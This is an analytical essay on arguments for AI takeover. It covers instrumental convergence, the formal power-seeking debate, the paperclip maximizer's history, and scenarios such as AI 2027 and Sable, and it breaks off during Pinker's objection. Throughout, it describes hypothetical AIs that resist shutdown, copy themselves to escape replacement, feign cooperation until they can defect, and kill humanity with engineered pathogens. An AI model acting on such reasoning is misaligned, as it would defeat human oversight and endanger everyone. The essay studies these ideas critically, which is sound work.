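# AI takeover scenarios as illustrations: the paperclip maximizer, nanotechnology, the Terminator, and their ridicule

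## The argument the scenarios were meant to explain

AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes, with or without killing people. The researchers who worry about it rely on a fairly abstract argument about goals and capability, which they have illustrated with stories, some of them lurid. The stories are much better known than the argument. When a blogger challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate, Pinker (2026) replied with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, in which he repeated his view that most of the "doomer scenarios are preposterous". The first he named was the paperclip maximizer "that consumes our bodies as raw materials".

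A critic who rightly dismisses the paperclip scenario has refuted any prediction that a machine will turn people into paperclips, but not the argument the scenario was meant to explain. Rejecting that argument requires denying one of its premises or showing that its conclusion does not follow. Absurd examples still matter, because if nobody could ever describe a plausible one, that would be a reason to suspect a premise, though it would not show which one.

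### Four premises

Philosophers have written the argument out at various lengths, but most versions contain these steps:

1. AI systems may become far more capable than humans.
2. High capability does not guarantee good goals.
3. Most goals give an AI reasons to gain resources and to stop people from switching it off.
4. A capable enough system that acted on those reasons could succeed.

The conclusion is that building such a system carries a serious risk of takeover, which is much weaker than saying that takeover will happen.

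**Capability.** The first premise concerns superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which doesn't include wisdom or kindness. The argument also needs the AI to be an agent, something with goals in the world that acts to achieve them. A pocket calculator meets neither condition, because it can only do arithmetic and has no goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) considers it an open question whether very capable systems have to be agents, but expects people to build agents anyway, because a system that carries out complex plans by itself can replace human labour.

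**Goals.** A satnav plans the fastest route equally well whether its owner is going to a hospital or to rob a bank. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis makes the general claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. One of his examples is an AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He argues that even if a really intelligent being saw that this goal was silly, it might not be moved to act on that judgement. And even if full rationality requires decent values, a system could lack that kind of rationality and still be superb at planning. His example, borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

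The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. In 2012 Bostrom added a practical claim, that a machine with a simple goal such as calculating pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare. That claim looks shakier now that engineers train systems on enormous quantities of human writing. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, told OpenAI's model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence against the old picture of a programmer typing in one line of instructions and a machine following it too literally. It is much weaker evidence about what a more capable agent would do, because the orthogonality thesis allows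 for a system that fully understands what people want and pursues something else.

That failure is called misalignment, which means that an AI pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Thorstad describes a small laboratory case of each of its two forms. In outer misalignment, the designers specify the wrong goal and the system pursues it faithfully. Researchers who wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top, and it learned to stand the red brick on end. In inner misalignment, training leaves the system with a goal other than the one it was trained for. Another system learned to open chests with keys in an environment where collecting keys was useful. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Neither case is frightening, and Thorstad points out that an AI that valued people drinking green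 tea slightly too much would also be misaligned. The takeover argument requires a much larger failure.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He gives the example of tax returns, which hardly anybody wants to fill in. People with very different plans all do it anyway, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of those plans.

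The idea goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, who called such tendencies "drives" and held that they would appear in advanced AI of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example was a robot that wants to play good chess. It can't play while switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. It also has a reason to get more computing power, which would improve its play, and to resist changes to its goal, which would make it play less. In a talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, said that the robot would try to break into other machines and copy itself, and would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The robot needs no anger or fear of death to act this way. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, mentions that the reasoning fails for "perverse" goals,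 such as turning oneself off, but sets them aside as irrelevant to most real systems.

The fourth premise, success, is that a system that reasons far better than humans would find a way around any barrier they set up, much as parents soon find the car keys their toddler has hidden. Bostrom adds that good behaviour beforehand would be poor reassurance. An AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced the most digits, and stop once it expected to produce more by getting rid of them.

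Of the four premises, this one gets the least support from the two founding papers. Bostrom's boldest claims are about a superintelligence with no serious rivals, and he admits that nobody fully understands how the reasoning changes when several comparable agents face one another. He also says that we can predict which means a superintelligence would value, but not the specific actions it would take to get them. So anyone who defends the premise has to maintain that the machine would win, even though they can't answer listeners' reasonable question of how.

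The short version also leaves out a step. Even if most possible agents would seek power, engineers might train that tendency out of the ones they build. Tarsney therefore adds a separate premise that nobody could be very confident of having done so before releasing the system. He says he is unsure how hard this will be.

### Is instrumental convergence true?

The third premise has drawn the closest philosophical attention, and the main complaint is that it conflates two claims: that many things would be useful to an AI, and that the AI would pursue them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants the first but argues that the second does not follow. He writes that being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take years and probably fail. Similarly, for an AI whose only goal is to fetch somebody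 a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources or upgrading its own mind would delay the delivery.

Gallow rejects the natural answer that becoming rich or clever would cost a superintelligence little. A cost is something the agent does not want, so calling the costs low already assumes something about what it wants, and the orthogonality thesis was supposed to rule out such assumptions.

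Gallow then tests the claim formally. He draws an agent's desires at random from the space of all possible desires, gives it a choice among *n* acts, and asks whether any act has a better than 1/*n* chance of being the rational one. He finds that the agent tends towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving its present desires, and towards choices that give it more options later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. He concludes that the tendencies he does find only weakly support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

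Thorstad takes the same objection further. Even if AI agents would probably pursue power, the takeover argument requires them to pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Wanting some of a thing is very different from being willing to do anything to get it. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it even if they could get away with it, and almost nobody seriously seeks world domination. People have other values too, and these limit what they will do for money.

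The reply comes from Tarsney, who wrote in answer to Gallow and to an earlier paper of Thorstad's. He agrees that nobody had properly proved the general claim and sets out to rescue what is right in it. Picture an agent choosing between two situations, A and B. Each offers a set of lotteries, that is, of probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent could bring about by acting one way or another. Tarsney takes power to be the size of that set, and he compares sizes in several ways. Two of them carry most of the weight:

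- If A offers every lottery that B offers and some more besides, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose A than B. It can never do worse in A, and for some goals it does strictly better.
- If B's lotteries lie wholly in the interior of A's set, so that A extends B's possibilities in every direction, the agent chooses A with probability 1. Whatever its favourite lottery in B, it can find one close by in A that shifts a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. It will even accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach A, provided the risk is small enough.

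Survival fits this pattern. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one that follows from doing nothing, and a surviving agent could also get roughly that lottery by doing nothing.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of situations by power can cover every case and also predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In situation A, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving an equal chance of each of the other nine. In situation B, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent content with every outcome but one prefers A, because B would leave a 1 in 12 chance of the bad outcome. An agent that wants exactly one outcome prefers B, which raises its chance from 1 in 9 to 1 in 4. We therefore can't say which situation gives an agent more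 power without knowing something about its goals.

But the difficulty shrinks when an agent has a real chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises its expected satisfaction can do better than that, whatever it wants, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore concludes that instrumental convergence is fairly useful for predicting the behaviour of a future AI with a good chance of near-total control, unless the AI already expects to do very well without power or would have to sacrifice a lot to get it. It may be of little use if there are many AI agents and even the strongest has no realistic chance of such control.

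The third premise seems true in a limited form. Its force depends on the first and fourth, because the prediction is strong only for a very capable system with a real prospect of winning. Tarsney's result does not settle the objection raised by Thorstad's bank robber example, since an AI might simply dislike seizing power, as most people do. Tarsney answers that someone who knows nothing about an agent's values should think such a dislike no more likely than a liking for it. That is fair for someone in that position, but an AI's makers are not wholly ignorant of its values, because they trained it. How much they can infer from the training is again the question of misalignment.

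### Four stories

This kind of argument is hard to explain without an example. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic over its handling of the risks, wrote in September 2026 that he needed to get better at explaining how AI would end humanity, and that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*. The four stories that have been the main illustrations all take their machines' abilities for granted, so none gives a doubter any reason to accept the argument's first premise.

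- The paperclip maximizer, which Bostrom put into print in 2003, is a superintelligence that wants as many paperclips as possible and turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips, and people take it to show the second and third premises.
- In the nanotechnology story a superintelligence designs microscopic machines, gets somebody to build the first of them, and kills everyone before anyone can react, which people take to show the fourth.
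- In the Terminator films a military computer network called Skynet turns on humanity when its operators try to shut it down, and audiences take this for the third premise, or quite often for the whole argument.
- *Slaughterbots*, a short film of 2017, shows swarms of tiny drones hunting down people by face recognition, and viewers take it to show the fourth premise, although the drones do just what the people who launched them intended.

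## Illustration, possible scenario and forecast

Whether a far-fetched detail damages a takeover story depends on what the author is using the story to claim. Suppose someone tells of an AI that a bank has built to trade shares. The AI learns that the bank will replace it on Friday, so it steals some money, rents servers in Iceland and copies itself onto them. An author could offer this little story as any of four things:

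- A thought experiment, which isolates a principle. The author claims that a system with the goal of trading shares has a reason to avoid replacement, and doesn't claim that any bank will ever build one.
- A possibility proof, which shows that at least one route exists. The author claims that an AI could get out of a bank's computers, because here is a way to do it. ("Proof" is a generous word, since the story is only as good as its weakest step.)
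- A lower-bound scenario, which describes the least a superintelligence could do. The author claims that it could do this or something more effective that no human has thought of.
- A forecast, which is a claim that particular events will happen, with a probability or a date. The author claims, say, a 60% chance that an AI will escape from a bank in this way by 2030.

We can tell a thought experiment, a possibility proof, a lower bound and a forecast apart by changing a detail and checking whether the author's claim still holds. Moving the servers to Norway matters only to a forecaster who had specified Iceland. If every company renting out servers starts to check its customers in person, the thought experiment survives, because the AI still has a reason to avoid replacement even if it can't act on it. The possibility proof fails until the author finds another way out, and the forecaster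 has to lower the 60% estimate. If the escape is instead made slower and easier to detect, the possibility proof stands because the AI still escapes, but the lower bound fails because its author claimed that the AI would be at least as good as the original one.

The test applies to the author's claim about a story, so the same story can pass when one person tells it and fail when another does. Yudkowsky, for example, has called his nanotechnology story a lower bound, and people who retell it as a forecast have much more to prove. The test also reveals evasion. If no change to any detail would bother the author, the story may be a good illustration, but it is not evidence for anything.

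A story can include dates without being a forecast. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a set of stories for people who hear that AI might kill everyone and ask "But how?". They sort the stories by who intends the killing, which may be nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, a small group of individuals, or the AI itself. In one story, AI companies automate most of their own research in 2025. By 2029 their robots are mining and manufacturing enough to build more robots. Eventually a robotics company caught up in a war with governments releases a deadly pathogen, hoping to bargain with the vaccine. AI companies did not automate most of their research in 2025, but this doesn't weaken the argument, because Critch and Tsimerman present the stories as possible, not inevitable. Showing that no company could make and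 spread such a pathogen would weaken at least that part of the argument.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Some authors decline to describe how an AI takeover would happen, arguing that we can predict who will win without predicting how. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, made this argument with a chess example in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He can't predict the next move of former world champion Garry Kasparov, and his best guess would be the same for a lesser grandmaster. But because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he predicts that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions where Kasparov has won. A draw or a loss would be evidence against that belief.

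His other example is a passenger whose friend is driving him to the airport in a strange city. The passenger can't predict any of the turns, but he can be confident of arriving because he knows that his friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route and knows the streets. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares update the chess example on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replacing Kasparov with the chess program Stockfish 17. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* they add that as an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will get what it wants.

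This argument is sound but limited. People can predict that they would lose to the chess engine Stockfish without listing its moves. Similarly, being unable to list a superintelligence's moves does not by itself refute the claim that it would take over.

But both examples start from known goals. The rules of chess define Kasparov's goal, and the passenger would be much less confident of reaching the airport if his friend had never agreed to go there. When we don't know an AI's goals, the forecast depends on instrumental convergence, the premise that the AI has a reason to want control whatever else it wants. If that premise is false, there may be no contest between the AI and humans.

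Unlike AI takeover, chess also has fixed rules and a long record of results from which players can estimate their chances. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal reports a rating of about 1,100 on the Elo scale, which uses past results to predict future ones. That gives titotal a 1 in 500 chance against a master rated 2,200 and about a 1 in 1.3 million chance against Stockfish 14, which has an estimated rating of 3,549. No superintelligence has ever competed against humanity, so nobody can calculate a rating for either side. The closest precedent is the dominance of humans over other animals, which is a single case and a rather different contest.

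Fixed rules matter because they give both players the same pieces. titotal, a blogger, wanted to know what happens when the sides are unequal, and took pieces away from Stockfish:

| Piece missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | Won 9 games out of 10 |
| Two bishops | Won about half |
| Rook | Lost about 20 in a row before a draw, then needed about 30 more games to win one |
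| Knight | Lost every time |

So a large enough advantage in resources can beat an enormous advantage in skill, and humans would start with nearly all the resources. titotal admits that real conflicts allow for secrets, new technology and betrayal, all of which favour the cleverer side, and that we can't learn from the experiment what humanity's equivalent of an extra queen would be.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* replied that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. Stockfish chooses its moves as if the other side will play perfectly, so it passes up the kind of attack that works on humans. LeelaQueenOdds, an engine trained against a model of strong human players, comfortably beats people of titotal's standard while playing without its queen. It took actual games to find this out, because nobody could have deduced from Stockfish's superiority which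 handicap would make the game even, or how much better a different engine would do.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman doubt that strategic brilliance is as useful in the world as it is in board games. They argue that large societies are chaotic and that past a certain point nobody can forecast events better than a person with a simple rule of thumb. As a hint that leadership takes more than intelligence, they cite Swedish data in which the heads of companies with at least 250 employees earned about three times as much as doctors, despite scoring lower on the army's cognitive tests. They also expect people to defend themselves with their own AI tools, built for short tasks and without long-term goals.

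The Swedish data cover only the narrow range of human ability, so we can't infer much from them about a mind far outside it. Chaos does the most damage to long, fragile plans, and an opponent that adjusts as it goes suffers less. Barak and Edelman were also writing when GPT-3 was a leading system, and companies have since put great effort into training AI to work through long tasks alone. Their point about defenders with AI tools remains more convincing, since humanity could probably use other AI systems against a hostile one, while a chess player can't call in a second engine.

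The chess argument shows that we don't need to know an AI's exact moves to predict that it would win, but it doesn't show that the AI would win. Whether it would depends on how big its advantage is and what people could use to counter it, and we can't learn either from chess.

### Ten routes and a shared premise

As an invented example, suppose that a takeover story has five steps, and that each has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%. The story probably won't come true, even though each step is more likely than not. A sixth step would lower the probability further, but psychologists have found that added detail tends to make a story feel more likely.

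Suppose there are ten routes to takeover, each with a 5% chance of working. If the routes are independent, so that the failure of one doesn't change the odds of the others, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one works. Someone who correctly judged each route very unlikely could therefore still badly underestimate the total chance of takeover.

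Independence is a generous assumption, though. All ten routes might depend on one premise, such as that the AI would seek control. Suppose this premise has a 30% chance of being true, and the 5% figures apply only if it is. The total is then 30% of 40%, or about 12%.

A critic with limited time would do better to attack the shared premise than any single route. Proving that one of the ten routes is impossible lowers the total from about 12% to about 11%, while persuading people to lower the probability of the premise from 30% to 10% reduces the total to about 4%. Similarly, people who want to raise the alarm add only about one percentage point by describing a tenth route, while better evidence for the premise could add far more.

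Judging a case by one story can also make it look too weak. If each of the five steps could also happen in a second way, equally likely and independent of the first, each step would have a 91% chance and all five together about 62%. The 17% from multiplying the original steps is correct for a forecast that things will happen in exactly that way, but it is too low an estimate of the outcome if the author offered the story as one way among several.

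### *AI 2027*

Real stories are harder to classify than the one about the bank. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, roughly month by month as it automates its research and loses control of the resulting AI. In the darker of the story's two endings, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes that ending and calls the work a forecast, "not just a thought experiment".

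"AI 2027" gives its goal as "predictive accuracy". It dates the arrival of an AI that outdoes the best human programmers to March 2027 and superintelligence to December of that year, in the hope that people will check years later who was right. Unlike the paperclip maximizer, it can be checked in this way, and people have already started. A discussion on the blog Second Thoughts cites estimates that the revenue of the leading AI companies had reached 80% of what the scenario predicted for that point, but that "uplift", roughly the speed-up people get from using AI, had reached only 17%.

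The authors built the scenario around their modal year for the arrival of AGI, so their forecast is easy to misstate. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at almost all mental work. The mode is the single most likely year for its arrival, and the median is the date by which they see a 50% chance that it will have arrived. To use invented figures again, someone could give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still have a median in 2031.

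The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median forecast of 2027 when the team began drafting in January 2024, but it had moved to 2028 by the time they published in April 2025. Eli Lifland's was already 2031. Scott Alexander had rewritten the text in a livelier style. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he asked whether the team really expected things to move so fast and answered, "Sort of no". They had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four in five of the ways they thought things might go.

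Newspapers reported little of this. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that several outlets had implied it was once confident of 2027. Some had also compared its old mode with its new medians, which exaggerated the change. The medians had still moved, to December 2030 for Kokotajlo and January 2035 for Lifland. The project conceded that it had not reported its old medians prominently, and it has added a note on the difference between the mode and the medians to the scenario's introduction.

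Pinker quotes that note accurately, including the longer medians. But he introduces it right after Alexander's estimate of a one in five to one in three chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and remarks that 2027 is about six weeks away. A reader could easily conclude that the authors considered 2027 the most likely year for the end of the world, when they actually chose it as the most likely year for AGI. In their scenario, AI wipes out humanity in 2030.

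*AI 2027* is a forecast in some places and something weaker in others, as changing its details shows. Renaming OpenBrain would not affect what the authors claim, but if superintelligence did not arrive until 2040, their forecast would have been a poor one. The status of the later chapters is less clear. The authors call their forecast up to the end of 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the rest, because until then they could extend existing trends. They think progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. Once the story's AIs are cleverer than people, the authors compare their task to guessing the moves of a much better chess player, and say they are "not particularly attached" to this version. The final chapters are close to a possibility proof.

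They could have stopped there and asserted that the AI would find a way to win. They decided against it because they thought the project would have lost much of its value, and having to fill in the steps had taught them a lot. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific hypothesis in detail is useful even when that hypothesis is unlikely.

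### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares also tell a detailed story, but they rely on it much less. The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about an AI called Sable, which explores many ways of gaining power. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Sable then designs and releases a highly infectious virus that seems mild.

*Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, says that the scenario "isn't a prediction". It explains that each choice in the story may look plausible, but after a few such choices the chance of that exact path is very low, which is the same point as the five-step calculation. *Why did you pick this setup?* says that the authors chose this version because it was plausible and easy to write. They set it close to the present for the same reason, and are unsure how soon such a thing could happen. They also list other ways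 it could begin. Researchers might find a breakthrough in how AIs learn or remember. Progress might stall for a decade until someone discovers a better algorithm. AI might also spread slowly through the economy, without any breakthrough, until one day the AIs could push humans aside if they tried. The authors suspect that a true account of the future would sound less believable than Sable, much as an account of social media would have baffled someone in 1925.

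AI in Context has in effect already run the test on Sable by making a 40-minute video version with a changed plot. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the changes. Several plot points were altered or dropped for simplicity. In the book, for example, Sable has a large set of mathematical problems to solve and the pandemic comes in several waves. The video makers also wanted an AI more like present ones, whereas the book's Sable can reason in raw numbers instead of words. None of these changes affects what Yudkowsky and Soares claim, so Sable is a possibility proof and not a forecast. It is also partly a lower bound, because they stress that Sable had plenty of other options.

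The book as a whole does make a forecast, in its title. The forecast is very confident, although it has no date and depends on somebody building a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares reconcile this confidence with their modesty about Sable by the same reasoning as in the chess example, that if almost every path leads to the same outcome, the outcome is easier to predict than the path. But one story can't show that almost every path leads there. Nor could the ten or a hundred stories that they mention as even more convincing, because authors choose which stories to tell. They accept that the arguments in the first part of the book have to "carry the case".

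In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu of the AI company Mechanize complain that one of the book's three parts is entirely a story and that most of the other chapters open with an allegory, where they had expected evidence. They find it hard to reply to something that is more a metaphor than an argument. Their description of the book is fair, but it gives critics no reason to spend time on the Sable story, since Yudkowsky and Soares have said they don't rely on it. The charge of unfalsifiability is stronger against the book's title than against a scenario like *AI 2027*, which anyone can compare with the news every month. Nobody can refute the title outright until somebody builds a superintelligence and people survive it.

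Yudkowsky and Soares invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story of their own. In their experience, optimistic stories tend to make the AI unrealistically weak or unrealistically easy to align with the goals its makers intended. A reader who thinks alignment is fairly easy will not find an easily aligned AI unrealistic, and another story about an AI like Sable will not change their mind, because it would assume that alignment is hard.

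## The paperclip maximizer

The paperclip maximizer first appeared in print in two sentences of a short conference paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). Bostrom wanted to convince researchers in systems theory and cybernetics that superintelligence would not be just another technology, but warned them that he only had space for a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas.

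He introduces paperclips in a list of ways a superintelligence would be unusual, to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. People are rarely willing slaves, but a superintelligence might want only to serve humanity and have no wish to free itself. Its only goal could equally be "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and it would then resist any attempt to change that goal.

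Bostrom mentions paperclips again near the end, when he discusses whether to speed up or delay the arrival of superintelligence. The makers of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves, or "a well-meaning team of programmers" might make a big mistake in its goal system. With such a mistake, the superintelligence might turn first the Earth and then increasing parts of space into "paperclip manufacturing facilities". A subtler mistake might produce a world that looks good to us now but lacks something essential to a good human life.

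Bostrom doesn't describe the programmers' mistake or say that anyone asked for paperclips. He also never mentions what happens to the people on Earth, who would presumably die. Despite this danger, he concludes that the overall risk is lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", partly because it could protect them from other dangers, such as terrorists with advanced nanotechnology.

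### Who thought of it

Yudkowsky thinks he came up with the paperclip maximizer. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), a podcast transcript from the research institute where he worked, Harris asks whether it came from Bostrom. "As far as I know, it's me," Yudkowsky replies, but adds that it could still be Bostrom. Someone had searched a mailing list's archives on his behalf, and if the idea started on that list, he was the first to write "paperclips".

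The earliest known mention of the paperclip maximizer is in a message that Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians list, where enthusiasts discussed future technology. He refers in passing to a hostile AI "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ended on 2 August of that year, and put it on his website at about the same time. Although this was almost five months later, people write conference papers well in advance, so Bostrom may have had the idea first. The two knew each other's work, and Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky twice, though not for the paperclips. Yudkowsky remembers sending an earlier and fuller message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but nobody seems to have claimed the money.

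The evidence slightly favours Yudkowsky as the first to use the example, but Bostrom published it first. The question of who originated it matters mainly because they drew different lessons from it.

### What each step needs

People who retell the story usually fill in the middle. The fullest version is probably the one in the wiki that the discussion site LessWrong shares with the AI Alignment Forum, by Multicore, Dixon-Luinenburg and Raemon, in *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. The steps depend on different premises of the takeover argument:

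| What happens | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Programmers build an AI that becomes far more capable than they are | Capability: such systems are possible |
| The AI wants paperclips and nothing else | Goals: high capability doesn't guarantee good ones, and here something has gone wrong |
| It makes itself cleverer, gathers resources and prevents people from switching it off or changing its goal | Instrumental convergence: these things help with almost any goal |
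| Nobody manages to stop it | Success: a capable enough system can overcome human resistance |
| It carries on until the Earth and much of space are paperclip factories | An extra assumption: its goal has no limit, and it wants nothing else that would make it stop |

A paperclip maximizer is dangerous only if it is capable enough to take over. The wiki entry's edit log, which lists Greenblatt, Arnold and colleagues as editors, contains an older passage about a paperclip maximizer of roughly human intelligence. It might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them or start making its own, as a hobbyist or a small manufacturer would. In most versions, the machine improves its own intelligence until nobody can compete with it. Multicore and colleagues add that this might not be necessary if society had already handed so much control to AI that a fairly limited system could seize the rest with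 some narrow trick.

A reader can accept one step of the argument and doubt the next. Econlib (2016), an economics site, published a blogger's reply to a numbered summary that listed orthogonality and instrumental convergence separately. The blogger agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of the orthogonality item too full of jargon to judge. According to the summary's item on instrumental convergence, the machine doesn't hate anybody, but people are made of atoms that it could turn into paperclips, so leaving them alive would mean fewer paperclips.

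The argument does not depend on the goal being paperclips. According to Multicore and colleagues, paperclips make a good example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because they carry no emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. An AI whose only goal was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, might turn all the matter it could reach into computers. Yudkowsky has also described an AI that is supposed to make people happy but measures happiness by smiles, and so fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

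The extra assumption in the last row deserves more attention than it gets. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that asking for a million paperclips instead of as many as possible may not avoid the disaster, because an AI could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly. If it wanted nothing else, it would have a reason to keep checking, and to build ever better equipment to check with, however small its remaining doubt. The argument is clever, but it depends heavily on the AI wanting nothing else. An AI that cared even slightly about the effort of checking would stop once another count was no longer worth it.

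### Obeying too well, or wanting the wrong thing

In the popular version, somebody puts an AI in charge of a paperclip factory and tells it to make paperclips, and it follows the instruction to a harmful extreme. Arun's *Let's make paperclips!* introduces the story as a thought experiment about "poorly specified" AI, in which people give a capable system a single objective. This is outer misalignment, because the people who chose the goal forgot to include everything else they cared about.

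Yudkowsky says he meant something else by the paperclip maximizer. He told Harris that he had been answering people who felt that humans had no right to constrain anything smarter than themselves, since whatever it created would surely be worthwhile. He sympathized strongly with this feeling but thought it rested on a factual mistake. He worried about an AI whose "randomly rolled utility function", an arbitrary rule for ranking outcomes, gave the top score to some tiny molecular shape that happened to look like a paperclip. The shape stood for anything that even a very broad-minded judge would find worthless.

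He complained to Harris that the factory version leaves this out. He said the first artificial general intelligence would come from a laboratory that was trying to build one, not arise by accident in a factory, and that the people at Google are not stupid enough to tell it to make paperclips. He fears that, because it is technically difficult to give an AI a particular goal and make it keep that goal, the AI will end up with a random one, a problem now called inner misalignment.

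The two versions call for different precautions. If the danger is a badly chosen goal, people can reduce it by choosing more carefully. But careful wording won't help much if training can leave an AI with a goal that nobody chose, and engineers then need a way to find out what goal the system has actually acquired. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, a LessWrong post, takes this to an extreme, claiming that even a request for ten paperclips would end in mass killing, however carefully we worded it. That is plainly untrue of present systems, as anyone can confirm by asking a chatbot for ten of something. The post attributes their good behaviour to their being too stupid to do otherwise, so its claim is a prediction about later systems.

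Probably neither lesson was clearly there at the start. In his message of March 2003, Yudkowsky doesn't explain how the AI came to want paperclips or mention molecular shapes. Bostrom's programmers make a mistake "in designing its goal system", which sounds more like outer misalignment, but they don't run a factory. Researchers only began to use the terms "inner" and "outer" alignment in 2019. In 2003, both men clearly meant that a very intelligent machine could have a worthless goal.

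In *Superintelligence*, the best-known book on the subject, Bostrom put an AI in charge of a factory and gave it the goal of maximising paperclip production. Yudkowsky described the popular factory version as a distortion that arose as people retold the story, but readers of the book got it directly from Bostrom.

### The squiggle maximizer

The editors of the LessWrong wiki eventually renamed the story. A version listed in a bibliography as *Paperclip maximizer (2022)* still credited Bostrom with the first description. By April 2023, the date of the last edit shown in *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, the entry had its new name and the machine's goal was "molecular squiggles". A historical note in the entry explained that many people had taken the story to be about outer misalignment.

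According to the edit log, the editors changed the credit for the idea twice. They replaced "First described by Bostrom" with a statement that he and Yudkowsky had discussed the idea in conversation around 2003, and then with one that Yudkowsky had first mentioned it on the Extropians list. In the historical note, they at first stated as fact that the original point was inner misalignment, but later wrote that Yudkowsky "has since stated" this.

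Some LessWrong readers objected that the editors were rewriting history. They argued that the two maximizers are different ideas with different lessons, and that even if one grew out of the other, a phrase's origin doesn't decide what it now means. They said that renaming the entry and the tag on existing posts had removed the paperclip maximizer as most people had known it. One reader also asked why anyone should expect molecular squiggles rather than paperclips or anything else, and said they had never seen an argument for it.

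The objectors have the better case on the history. Bostrom published the story first, and the only surviving evidence for what Yudkowsky meant in 2003 is what he said much later. The renamed entry is also inconsistent, because the machine's goal is squiggles in one sentence, and a few lines later it improves its intelligence to accumulate paperclips. The editors had a reasonable purpose. Someone who knows only the factory story will probably conclude that better instructions are the solution, which Yudkowsky thinks is badly wrong. But the editors could have explained this in a second entry and left the first one unchanged.

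### Too clever to misunderstand

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker made what has become the standard objection to the story. He found it absurd that an AI could be brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains and still cause havoc through an elementary misunderstanding. Working out what a speaker means in context, he argued, is part of being intelligent. With its premises written out, the objection runs:

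1. An AI could conquer the world only if it understood the world, including people, extremely well.
2. An AI that understood people that well would know that someone who asks for paperclips doesn't want to die for them.
3. An AI that knew what people meant would do what they meant.
4. So an AI that could conquer the world would not turn it into paperclips.

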